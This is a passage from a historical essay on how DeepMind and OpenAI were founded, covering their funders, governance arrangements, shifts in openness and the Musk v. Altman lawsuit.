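Here π is an agent, μ is an environment, and V is the agent's expected reward in that environment. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, and the sum runs over every computable environment. An environment with a 10-bit program counts about a thousand times as much as one with a 20-bit program. An agent therefore scores well by succeeding in many different environments, especially simple ones.

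The measure does not depend on whether the rewards are good for people, so a machine could score very highly while pursuing a disastrous goal. This fits Yudkowsky's later view that intelligence does not imply morality. But the measure also suggests that researchers can make progress without any theory of human values, by building a single program and seeing how many different games it can learn.

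Biographies of Legg often mention that the thesis won a $10,000 prize from the Canadian Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The evidence is rather thin, since iiab.live's *Shane Legg*, a copy of his Wikipedia entry, traces the prize to the introduction to an email interview on a self-published blog. The prize is probably real, because Legg answered the interviewer's questions and does not seem to have objected to the introduction. But it rewarded work he had already finished, so it shows that people around the institute admired his research but not that they paid for it or shaped it.

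### What Legg rejected

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (September 2008), Yudkowsky described realising that he did not know enough to build a safe AI and had to stop. Legg replied in the comments. He took Yudkowsky to mean that one should find an extremely robust solution to Friendly AI before building a powerful AGI. "Practically, I think this strategy is risky," he wrote. He thought people who worked on Friendliness without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things. He also expected solving Friendliness to take longer than building the first AGI, so a group that began with Friendliness was unlikely to build AGI first.

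Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, answered that there was no point in reaching AGI faster unless the plan led to a good outcome. Yudkowsky denied that the two problems were separate. "'Do the right thing' is not a module, it is the AI," he wrote. He complained that people who wanted to build AGI kept warning him that someone else would build it first if he delayed, although they did not understand even the basic problems he had already worked out. Legg replied that Yudkowsky's group was one small team among many, attempting a harder version of the problem with fewer of the available methods, and so its work was unlikely to affect the future of humanity.

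In the same discussion, Carl Shulman accepted that it can make sense to relax some precautions to beat a more reckless rival, but warned that the argument goes wrong when people apply it in a biased way. This is a serious problem for anyone who starts an AI company, because founders have a strong incentive to believe that their rivals are the reckless ones.

Legg was right about the order of events. Companies have built very capable general models before anyone has a complete theory of how to make a superintelligence safe. Much of today's safety research consists of experiments on actual models, which fits his first reason. Nesov's objection still stands, since winning the race does not help if the winner's AI is unsafe.

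Legg took the danger seriously. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) reports a talk Legg gave on 31 October 2009 to about 50 people at UKH+, a British transhumanist group. He assumed that in the early 2020s desktop computers would perform a quadrillion operations per second, researchers would have powerful algorithms for a kind of layered neural network, and neuroscientists would understand fairly well how the brain learns from reward. Many groups would then be working on brain-like AGI. The most promising would get access to supercomputers a thousand times faster than the desktops, and a superintelligence might suddenly appear. On his last slide, Legg added that there would still be no practical theory of Friendly AI.

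The forecast has held up well in some respects. In 2022, supercomputers reached the speed he expected, and layered neural networks became the basis of the most capable systems. The neuroscience mattered less, since language models draw little on detailed knowledge of the brain's reward system.

In 2011, with DeepMind already at work, Legg told an interviewer that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered disease close behind. He put the chance that humans would die out within about a year of human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and said nobody had a good estimate. He expected a human team to make the first big step beyond human level, and the machine to improve itself only after that. This path was closer to ordinary engineering than Yudkowsky's seed AI was. Legg also feared that if the wider world began to take the risk seriously, governments and large companies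 might "secretly panic" and start an arms race.

So he was helping to build what he considered the century's greatest danger. The 2008 argument makes this easier to understand. If somebody was going to build AGI before anyone solved Friendliness, a person worried about safety might do more good inside a leading project than outside it. But every new project also gives the others a reason to hurry, which weakens the argument.

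### Hassabis and Suleyman

Legg met Hassabis in 2009 at University College London, where both did research at the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit. The Live Forever Club's short biography *Shane Legg* traces the idea for DeepMind to their shared curiosity about how AI could benefit society. This link is much better established than the prize, since both men have often described it.

Hassabis took a very different route. *The Infinity Machine*, Mallaby's (2026) history of DeepMind, describes a boy from a poor North London family who was a chess prodigy by five and a gifted programmer in his teens. At 17 he helped design *Theme Park*, a bestselling computer game about running an amusement park, and before he turned 18 he rejected a seven-figure offer. After a computer science degree at Cambridge, he ran his own games studio until 2005, then did a doctorate in neuroscience, studying memory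 and imagination.

Games and neuroscience explain much of what DeepMind later did. In 2013 it showed that one program could learn to play several old Atari games from the images on the screen, and in 2016 its program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. But Legg's thesis also pointed toward programs that learn games. Wood reports that by 2009 a simplified version of AIXI had learned noughts and crosses and a version of *Pac-Man*. In his 2011 interview, Legg said that a machine that could learn a really wide range of games, and carry what it learned from one to another, would mean that AGI was getting close.

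Suleyman, a friend of Hassabis's younger brother, had even less to do with transhumanism. He left Oxford to help set up a telephone helpline for young Muslims, worked on human rights policy for the mayor of London, and later helped start a consultancy that brought opposing groups together to deal with social problems. Nothing in this suggests that he saw government as useless or hostile. He later helped lead DeepMind's attempts to create outside oversight.

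### An investor who wanted to escape politics

Thiel, a German-born investor who had studied philosophy and law at Stanford, co-founded the online payment company PayPal and was the first outside investor in Facebook. In *The Education of a Libertarian* (2009), an essay for the online magazine Cato Unbound, he wrote, "I no longer believe that freedom and democracy are compatible." As a student he had tried to advance freedom through political argument, but felt that he had mainly preached to people who already agreed. Twenty years later he had given up on that method.

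His explanation was that capitalism is not very popular with voters. He blamed this partly on the increase in welfare recipients since 1920 and partly on women's votes. After an angry response, he added that he did not want to take away anyone's vote, but had little hope that voting would make things better. He thought libertarians should look for "an escape from politics in all its forms", and that new technology could provide one.

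Much of this would have been familiar to an Extropian. Thiel rejected what he called the ideology that everyone must die. He recalled that PayPal's founders had wanted to create a world currency beyond the control of any government, much as Hal Finney had hoped in 1993. He also supported Patri Friedman's plan for permanent settlements at sea. Friedman was the son of David Friedman, whose book *The Machinery of Freedom* had been on Max More's reading list. Thiel used the same phrase in his conclusion, suggesting that the fate of the world might depend on a single person who "builds or propagates the machinery of freedom".

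This is close to Yudkowsky's preference for local strategies, in which one capable group does what a majority cannot or will not do. But the only three technologies Thiel named that might provide an escape were the internet, space travel and settlements at sea, not AI. The essay explains why he might like the idea of a few people changing the world without asking permission, but it is not direct evidence of why he invested in DeepMind.

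Thiel did not stay out of politics for long. In 2016 he pledged $1.25 million to support Donald Trump, one of his better-known donations (Morris, 2016). In a later interview with the Hoover Institution, he said his good reason for calling himself a libertarian was still that he believed in less government and more individual rights, but that the label could also be "somewhat cowardly."

Thiel supported the Singularity Institute, now called MIRI. MIRI's *Top Contributors*, last updated in April 2026, lists a total of $1,627,000 from the Thiel Foundation. Thiel appears among the past contributors, so he has given little or nothing in the last five years. Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism, is now by far the largest donor, with $15.9 million.

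### The Summit and the first money

From 2006 the Singularity Institute organised an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. The science writer Razib Khan described the 2009 meeting in *Singularity Summit 2009*. Robin Hanson, Anders Sandberg, Goertzel and Hutter all spoke. Thiel gave a pessimistic talk about the economy, arguing that the world had changed surprisingly little since the 1950s and that forecasts of growth relied on inventions that might not come. He also joined Yudkowsky on a panel, where Khan thought Thiel seemed slightly out of place. Khan went mostly to socialise, and expected to gain more from the people he met in bars than from the talks.

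Hassabis and Legg used the next Summit, held in San Francisco in August 2010, in much the same way. *Some Singularity Summit 2010 videos now up* (2010), a LessWrong post, lists Hassabis's talk as "Combining systems neuroscience and machine learning: a new approach to AGI" and Legg's as "Universal measures of intelligence". Yudkowsky also spoke.

Their real purpose was to meet Thiel. By the usual account, which comes largely from Hassabis, they got their chance at a party at Thiel's house. Hassabis knew that everyone there would be pitching a company, so he talked about chess instead. He suggested that the game is so good because of the tension between the bishop and the knight, which are worth about the same but move differently. Thiel, a strong player, was interested enough to invite the two men back the next day. The story is polished, and no independent record of the conversation exists,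 but DeepMind's *The Podcast* (2019) also credits chess with helping Hassabis get his first funding.

The company's first accounts begin on 23 September 2010, the month after the Summit. It was then a shell company called Friars 2022 Limited. Thiel's venture capital firm, Founders Fund, reportedly put about £1.4 million (about $2.25 million at the time) into the first round. This was more than the Thiel Foundation has given the Singularity Institute in total. Thiel wanted the company to move to California, but Hassabis insisted on staying in London.

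Thiel may deserve less credit than he usually gets. Mallaby says Luke Nosek, another founder of PayPal and a partner at Founders Fund, championed the investment when most investors thought AI was a dead end. According to Shortform's *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis* (2026), a summary of a podcast interview, Thiel contributed by encouraging his partners to make unpopular bets and giving them the freedom to do so. This makes the investment look less like a political project and more like ordinary venture capital, which earns most of its money from a few unlikely successes.

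Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, did not take part in DeepMind's first funding round. His fund invested in the second and third, and ended up with about 1% of the company, worth roughly £4 million at the reported sale price. He is often mentioned beside Thiel as the man who funded DeepMind, a description he has called "moderately misleading". But he was a convinced supporter of Yudkowsky's institute, and has given it $1,631,447, almost exactly as much as Thiel. He has said that he invested in AI companies partly to have some influence over how carefully they worked.

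The evidence that the circle helped launch DeepMind is therefore strong, but it covers only the introduction and the early money. Other investors joined later, including Elon Musk and a Hong Kong firm, and the company raised tens of millions of dollars before the sale. DeepMind might well have found another first investor, but in 2010 few people with money to spare took the idea of AGI seriously.

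### A company, and a quiet one

Hassabis and Legg decided not to stay at the university because they thought AGI would require far more people and computers than an academic could get. A new lecturer applies for grants for small, well-defined projects, and may wait decades to run a large laboratory. Investors could provide millions of pounds at once and would let the founders hire whom they liked. These reasons were practical and didn't depend on libertarian politics. But a company's owners eventually expect something in return, which is why Yudkowsky had ruled out venture capital in 2000.

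The founders were careful about how they described their aim. Hal Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* (2019) opens with Hassabis on stage at the 2010 Summit, hesitating just before he said "AGI", as though he had only then realised that he was announcing his ambition. The hesitation cannot have hidden much, since the term was in the title of his talk and the audience was used to it.

Outside this circle, using the term AGI could hurt the company. Most AI researchers in 2010 regarded AGI as a subject for cranks, and the founders wanted to hire those researchers. At the time of the sale, DeepMind had a single-page website, where it described its work as general-purpose learning algorithms and said the first applications would be in simulations, online shopping and games. Because it was a small company, it also didn't have to publish much about its finances.

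This was a milder form of secrecy than Yudkowsky had once recommended. The founders were protecting their reputation and their lead, and there is little sign that they thought their results were too dangerous to share. DeepMind became known for publishing in leading scientific journals, but it has grown more guarded since the success of ChatGPT. In 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that it was delaying some papers to avoid helping competitors.

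### The conditions of the sale

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, for a price the *Financial Times* put at £400 million. The founders also asked for a promise that nobody would use their technology for military purposes or surveillance, and for a board to oversee ethics and safety. Google agreed to both.

Although they sold the company to Google, DeepMind's founders tried to keep Google's management from controlling any AGI it created. Hodson revealed in 2019 that the two companies had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which would put the ethics board in control of AGI instead.

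The agreement was an ingenious piece of private law that an anarcho-capitalist might have admired, but nobody was well placed to enforce it. DeepMind's founders now worked for the other party, and anyone else who might have wanted to enforce it did not know it existed. It was also hard to say when the agreement would apply, because people disagree about what counts as AGI.

The board achieved very little. Google never published a list of its members. The board held its one known meeting in 2015, at the headquarters of Musk's rocket company SpaceX, and some attendees had AI interests of their own. In 2025 Google also dropped its 2018 public promise not to develop AI for weapons. Hassabis and another executive signed the announcement, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security.

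### In search of independence

DeepMind tried a different approach in its health business. It had obtained the records of about 1.6 million patients from a London hospital trust to develop an app that warned doctors of kidney failure. In 2016 it appointed a panel of outside reviewers, who could inspect its work and publish their findings. Their reports were critical, but they could not make the company do anything. In 2018 Google announced that it would absorb the health team, and the panel ended. The most consequential check on the project came from Britain's data protection regulator, which found in 2017 that the hospital trust had broken the law when it shared the records.

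The founders also spent years negotiating with Google for more independence. One of their ideas was to turn DeepMind into a "global interest company", which would have independent directors and serve the public as well as its owner. Google refused, and the talks ended in 2021. The founders had little bargaining power because DeepMind depended on Google for computers and salaries. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, wrote off more than £1 billion that DeepMind owed. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group, Google Brain, and put Hassabis in charge of both.

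Mallaby returns to these failures throughout his book. The Wire's review, *The People Who Are Building AI Don't Know What They Are Doing*, lists the health panel among a series of governance experiments that all failed. Mallaby had unusually good access, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis* mentions more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis. The book is therefore a rich source on what the founders wanted, but it leans towards Hassabis's view of why they did not get it.

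The founders spent seven years trying to limit what their owner could do, which is evidence that libertarian money did not simply produce a libertarian laboratory. People who believed that markets would take care of safety would not have done this. But until the talks failed, nearly all their solutions were private arrangements that they designed themselves and negotiated in secret. In that respect they had more in common with the Singularity Institute than with Bill Hibbard, who had wanted inspectors and a law.

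### Hassabis and international oversight

Hassabis has also argued for public oversight, whereas Yudkowsky in 2000 advised keeping copies of AI work abroad in case of regulation. Hassabis has proposed an international research centre for AGI modelled on CERN, and an agency to monitor dangerous projects as the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors nuclear material. In June 2026 he told an audience at Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that he feared a "race to the bottom" among the leading laboratories, and called for "smart regulation" that could keep up with the technology.

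It is harder to know how much weight to give these statements. A company risks little by calling for an international body while no government is about to create one, and Google has continued to compete as hard as anyone. On the other hand, Hassabis has spoken for years of wanting scientific cooperation, which is consistent with his career. *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Mallaby's history, points to a tension between his view of himself as a pure scientist who wants to understand reality and his strong identification with Ender Wiggin, the boy in Orson Scott Card's novel *Ender's Game* whose decisions settle a war between humans and another intelligent species. As a scientist he might be content to share the work with an international centre, but his identification with Ender suggests he would need to be in command.

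At Stanford, Hassabis predicted that people would look back on the present as "the foothills of the singularity". Using the word once identified someone as a member of a small circle, but it now reveals little about a person's background. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) quotes Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, saying that the singularity has already begun. It also reports that in August 2026 Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of Google DeepMind to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. The laboratory had no independent board, so its caution had depended heavily on the person running it.

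## Why was OpenAI founded in the name of openness, and why did it close?

Elon Musk was an investor in DeepMind when Google bought it in January 2014, and according to his biographer Walter Isaacson he tried to stop the sale. On 11 December 2015 he helped announce a competitor, OpenAI, a nonprofit that would encourage its researchers to publish their papers and code and share any patents with the world. Musk's main partner was Sam Altman, who ran Y Combinator, a Californian firm that invests in start-ups. The other leading founders were the software engineer Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, a well-known AI researcher whom they hired from Google. OpenAI now keeps the design of its best models secret, and investors valued it at $852 billion in March 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

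Much of the founders' correspondence is public because Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of betraying the nonprofit's purpose. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation on LessWrong, puts the emails in order. Each side released what helped it, and the founders probably settled the most delicate matters by telephone. But most of the emails date from before the founders fell out, so they are better evidence of motive than the founders' testimony to a jury ten years later.

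### The quarrel with Larry Page

Musk explained OpenAI's founding to the jury by saying he had asked Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. By Musk's account, reported in Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, Page answered that this would be fine as long as the AI survived, and called Musk a "speciesist" for caring more about humans. Musk then wondered what the opposite of Google would be, and decided on "an open-source nonprofit".

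Page has said very little about this in public, but another witness, the physicist Max Tegmark, heard him argue with Musk at a party and reported the word in a 2017 book. Page's opinion would not have shocked the Extropians, who had heard much the same from Hans Moravec. Musk was defending ordinary humanity against an old transhumanist idea.

OpenAI probably grew out of more than the one insult on which Musk pinned its whole story (Fortune, 2026). Accounts date the quarrel anywhere from 2013 to 2015, and emails from the time show a broader worry that Google would own AGI because it owned DeepMind. In November 2015 Musk wanted to call the new laboratory "Freemind", in contrast to what he called DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach" (Field, *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, a catalogue of the trial exhibits). Three months later he wrote that DeepMind was causing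 him "extreme mental stress".

The emails contain little evidence that Demis Hassabis wanted to rule anything. But his efforts to limit Google's control over AGI were secret, so outsiders had no particular reason to rely on them.

### A Manhattan Project without the government

Altman proposed the laboratory in an email to Musk on 25 May 2015. He had considered whether humanity could stop developing AI and concluded "almost definitely not". If AI was coming anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project for AI". A nonprofit would hold the technology on behalf of the world, and the researchers would earn what they could at a successful start-up.

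Yudkowsky had reasoned similarly about nanotechnology in 2000, and Shane Legg about AGI in 2008. Carl Shulman's warning about biased judgements of rivals applies to Altman too, since Altman did not say why a new laboratory would be more careful than Google. He also did not ask whether a new competitor would make Google hurry, although adding teams makes a disaster more likely in Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race.

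A month later Altman sent a fuller plan. The laboratory would create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", which he described as the distributed version of the future that seemed safest. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. If it was unclear what that meant, five people would decide. Altman proposed himself, Musk, Bill Gates and the internet billionaires Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

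The plan to spread the power of AI widely began with a committee of five rich men from the technology industry. Altman may have meant this to be temporary, but he did not mention any way for the public to replace them.

### Did the founders distrust government?

The name "Manhattan Project" makes the state's absence more noticeable, since the original was a government programme. But Altman was not hostile to regulation in 2015. Early that year, in *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, he wrote that the United States and every other government should regulate its development.

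He proposed that companies periodically show regulators what their systems could do, without having to explain how. Past a certain point, they might have to work only on computers cut off from any network, get human approval for each round of self-improvement, and let outsiders review parts of the code. He did not expect these precautions to work against anything except accidents. He thought a well-funded group was more likely to succeed than a lone inventor, and that American companies would keep their large lead despite a little regulation.

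Altman also wanted a rule that the first superhuman AI must never harm humanity. He took the idea from Isaac Asimov's stories and admitted that nobody knew how to implement it. Yudkowsky had predicted in 2001 that legislators would propose a similar rule. The rest of Altman's list is closer to Bill Hibbard's proposal for inspectors than to anything the Singularity Institute wanted. Altman thanked Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, among others, for reading drafts.

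Altman expressed some distrust of government in the essay. He thought technology was often over-regulated, and wrote that the United States had "broken all trust with the tech community" in the past couple of years. He was probably thinking of the mass surveillance that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. But he concluded from this that America needed a new agency, which is not what a libertarian would conclude.

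In his first email to Musk, Altman promised that the laboratory would comply with all regulation and "aggressively support" it. The two men were also considering a public letter in favour of regulation. Altman suggested waiting to release it until the laboratory was under way, and offered to leave Musk's name off. There is little sign that the letter was ever published.

Two years later the founders still expected the state to become involved. When Musk forwarded an article about China's plans for AI, Brockman answered that OpenAI should remain a nonprofit until the end of 2017, then become a company, and finally a "Government project (when: ??)". The same month, Musk told a meeting of American state governors that AI needed regulation before something went wrong. He testified in 2026 that he had also warned President Obama at a meeting in 2015. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy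 in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked whether anyone else had ever said that the meeting with Obama was about AI safety.

Contempt for government therefore explains little about why OpenAI was private. The founders seem to have thought that governments would act too late. They had money and contacts, and believed they could hire many of the best researchers within months. Like Yudkowsky, they preferred a project that a few people could start immediately. Peter Thiel, who had written of wanting to escape politics, was among the donors OpenAI named at its launch, but there is no sign in the emails that he shaped the plan.

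### What "open" meant in 2015

Altman expected openness to make AI safer. He argued in an interview at the launch that most people are good and together can contain the bad ones. He thought many AIs could likewise stop the occasional bad actor, whereas a single AI far more powerful than everything else might go wrong with nothing to oppose it. Musk's draft of the announcement described AI as an extension of individual human wills, spread widely "in the spirit of liberty". Peterson and colleagues wanted a similar balance among many AGIs, and a sudden takeoff is a problem for both proposals.

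The founders also used openness to recruit researchers. Musk told Altman that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent". OpenAI could not match what Google and Facebook paid, but many good researchers want to publish. When Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to the new staff, he asked Musk's permission to add $100,000 to $200,000 a year to everyone's pay.

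In private, the promise had limits from the beginning. In June 2015 Altman expected a continuing discussion about which work to release. In October he proposed a Safety Board, with himself and Musk as its first members, to act as a "second key" before OpenAI released anything dangerous. In November he planned bylaws requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might threaten humanity.

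The blogger Scott Alexander objected to the public version within a week. In *Should AI be open*, an essay the Future of Life Institute republished, he complained that people kept asking who would "use" a superintelligence, as though it were a kitchen appliance. Someone whose name the court redacted sent the essay to Musk, who forwarded it to his partners on 2 January 2016.

Sutskever replied that the worry depended on a "hard takeoff", in which an AI suddenly becomes far more capable. If that happens and a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. He agreed that it made sense "to start being less open" as AI came closer. The "open" in OpenAI, he wrote, meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but it was "totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything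 was still right for the time being, "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" to the email five minutes later.

This is a real safety argument, much like the one Bostrom published the following year. Sutskever made it before OpenAI had anything to sell, so the founders probably didn't invent the danger later as an excuse. But Sutskever also recommended that OpenAI attract researchers with a policy he expected to abandon. Brockman was more candid that March, when he wrote in draft answers for a fact-checker at *Wired* that giving away research was the best approach in the short term, and that it might later be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately.

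### Who would control it?

By 2017 the founders had realized that AGI would cost much more than they had expected. Sutskever reported in June that 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly, and that the computers needed to compete had become 10 to 100 times larger. In July he wanted to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible. He thought the hardware for AGI might eventually cost up to $10 billion. No nonprofit could easily raise that much, and Musk had wondered as early as December 2016 whether making OpenAI a nonprofit had been a mistake.

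The founders therefore began to design a company, and immediately had to settle who would control it. One version of the share table gave Musk 51.2% and the other three founders 11% each. Musk wanted to appoint four directors and have the other founders appoint three. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control" but that this would change quickly. He imagined the board growing to perhaps 16 members, which would leave his appointees with a quarter of the votes. In a timeline written to answer his lawsuit, OpenAI (2024) described this as a demand for "absolute control". That description omits his expectation that his share of the votes would fall, though nothing would have forced him to let that happen.

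Sutskever and Brockman nearly accepted, but on 20 September 2017 they changed their minds and wrote to Musk and Altman under the heading "Honest Thoughts". They said Musk had claimed not to want control of AGI, but had shown in the negotiations that control was extremely important to him. They argued that OpenAI existed "to avoid an AGI dictatorship", by Hassabis or anyone else, so it made no sense to create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. They also rejected his argument that their freedom to resign would restrain him, because once a company was close to AGI, it would matter more than any individual in it.

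They also questioned Altman's motives. They did not understand why he wanted so much to be chief executive, and asked whether AGI was really his main aim and how it fitted his political goals. They admitted that they had not raised the question of control earlier because they hoped to make money within two or three years.

Musk ended the discussion nine minutes after receiving the email, telling the others to leave or to continue as a nonprofit. In January 2018 he wrote that OpenAI was headed for certain failure relative to Google. He forwarded a suggestion by Andrej Karpathy, who had moved from OpenAI to Tesla, that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla for funding. The others refused, and Musk left the board in February. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* traces Altman's later appointment as chief executive to this struggle.

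The four men in this episode disagreed about which of them could be trusted. It is hard to find a dispute about safety, since all four said they feared the same thing. Karpathy also gave a commercial reason to publish less. He argued that if OpenAI could not compete with Google but kept publishing, it might be making things worse by helping Google "for free", since Google could copy any advance and use it on a larger scale.

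### The charter

OpenAI published a charter in April 2018, after Altman had sent Musk a draft and Musk had replied "Sounds fine". The charter said OpenAI's primary duty was to humanity, and committed it to avoiding uses of AI that would "unduly concentrate power". It also said publicly that OpenAI expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce its traditional publishing, as Sutskever had told his colleagues more than two years earlier. OpenAI expected to share more research on safety, policy and standards.

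That division is sensible, and nearly the one Bostrom had recommended. But the charter did not mention competition as a reason to publish less, although Karpathy had raised it in January and the founders were looking for investors.

In the charter's most unusual clause, OpenAI promised that if a careful project with good values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing and help. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. The promise could reduce the pressure to cut corners if rivals believed it. But OpenAI would judge for itself whether a rival was careful and close enough, so it is hard to see how anyone could hold it to the clause.

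### GPT-2

OpenAI first applied the new policy in February 2019, to a language model called GPT-2. The model was trained on about eight million web pages to predict the next word, and it could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of plausible prose. OpenAI published a paper but withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, because it feared that people would use it to produce fake news, spam or impersonations. It immediately released a version about a twelfth of the size, then larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

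Many researchers thought this was a publicity stunt, and complained that OpenAI was frightening people about a model that others could soon reproduce. In Bostrom's terms, OpenAI had withheld the data but had announced the idea. In August two recent graduates of Brown University did reproduce the model, and released a copy that they had trained with roughly $50,000 worth of computing.

Still, safety was probably the main reason for the delay. OpenAI had no product based on GPT-2 and eventually gave the model away, which a company protecting a valuable asset would not have done. It also used the nine months to work with outside researchers on how people might misuse the model. The fears about GPT-2 itself were exaggerated, but OpenAI's officials argued that laboratories should practise withholding models before they had a truly dangerous one, and that seems reasonable.

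### The investors arrive

On 11 March 2019, less than four weeks after announcing GPT-2, OpenAI created a company under the nonprofit's control. It said it would need many billions of dollars and had been unable to raise that much as a charity. Investors in the first round could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would belong to the nonprofit. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could own a stake in the company, and those who did could not vote when the investors' interests conflicted with the mission.

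The founders openly gave a commercial reason for this step. They also tried to solve the problem of control, which they had failed to do in 2017, by giving a board with no financial interest authority over the investors. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July. Its rights to OpenAI's technology did not extend to AGI, so a great deal of money depended on how AGI was defined. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) cites leaked documents in which the two companies tied the definition to $100 billion in profits.

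After this, OpenAI usually gave safety and business reasons together. It described its next model, GPT-3, in a detailed paper in 2020, but let people use the model only through a paid service. OpenAI said that the income would pay for research and that it could cut off customers who misused the service. Both statements were true, and both were reasons for the same policy, so it is hard to tell how much safety mattered.

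The release of GPT-4 in March 2023 is better evidence of why OpenAI closed. OpenAI published a long report that omitted the model's size, training data and methods, and the report cited both competition and safety as reasons. By then OpenAI had closed further than it had suggested in 2015. Sutskever, its chief scientist, told *The Verge* that competition was the more important reason at that point, though he expected safety to overtake it. He also said OpenAI had been wrong to share so much in the past.

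Competition later pushed OpenAI slightly back toward openness. In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a strong model that anyone could download, Altman said OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open models. That August, OpenAI released two downloadable language models, its first since GPT-2, though they were well behind its best systems.

### The board uses its power

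The nonprofit's directors used their authority to dismiss Altman in November 2023 because they did not think he was consistently candid with them. According to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, Sutskever, one of the directors, testified that he had been considering his concerns about Altman's leadership for about a year. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, testified that Altman had undermined her and had not always told the truth.

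Altman returned within five days. More than 700 of about 770 employees, eventually including Sutskever, threatened to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned, and most of the directors left. Yudkowsky had once wanted engineers to be able to make much the same threat against a bad board, but OpenAI's staff made it against a board that was trying to restrain the company. Many of them also stood to make a lot of money from a planned sale of shares. The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not keep the organisation together without him.

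In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the company into a public benefit corporation, a business that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit, and to end the nonprofit's control of it. In May 2025, after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it decided to leave the nonprofit in control, and it completed the conversion that October. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and owns about 26% of it, slightly less than Microsoft. Investors' profits are no longer capped. Musk had registered a public benefit corporation in September 2017, as the company he expected to control.

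OpenAI defended the change by pointing to the enormous cost of competing. A safety argument is harder to find, except the general one that a careful company does no good if it falls behind. The public officials probably did more to preserve the nonprofit's authority than OpenAI's own arrangements did, because they could block the conversion.

### Paying former staff for silence

OpenAI was also secretive about its own conduct. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that the company asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it. People who refused could lose shares they had already earned, and those who signed were forbidden to mention that the agreement existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, refused to sign and gave up what he expected to be about 85% of his family's wealth.

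Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's shares. *Vox* then published company documents containing such terms, some with his signature. He may have signed without reading closely, but that would be a weak defence for someone who had promised unusual accountability. Within days OpenAI told former employees it would not enforce the agreements, and said it had never taken anyone's shares.

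No safety reason can justify these terms. OpenAI's confidentiality agreements already barred people from revealing how to build a dangerous model. The ban on criticism covered opinions, including the opinion that OpenAI was being careless. It applied to the people best able to warn the public, and it had a large effect because their shares had become so valuable.

### How the lawsuit ended

The trial began in Oakland in late April 2026. OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyers accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning the charity's mission and enriching themselves with Microsoft's help. Musk told the jury that a company could help the nonprofit but "can't become the main thing", according to Bloomberg Tax's *Musk Recounts Losing Trust in Motives of OpenAI’s Other Leaders* (2026). Savitt answered with what he called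 "a tale of two Elons", Courthouse News reported, pointing out that Musk had known of the plans for a company in the early years. Musk also had to concede that his own AI company, xAI, was run for profit.

On 18 May the nine jurors took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The time limit was three years, and the jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original structure (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). Musk called the ruling a technicality and announced an appeal (The Decoder, *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss*, 2026). The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because whether he had sued in time was a question of fact.

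No court has therefore decided whether the founders broke their promise. The emails weaken both sides' cases. Musk agreed in 2016 that OpenAI need not share its science, and in 2017 he was willing to turn it into a company if he could lead it, so he is not a credible defender of the original ideal. But his inconsistency does not show that OpenAI kept its promise to the people it had recruited, or to the public, which had heard only the simpler version.

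### From licences to lobbying

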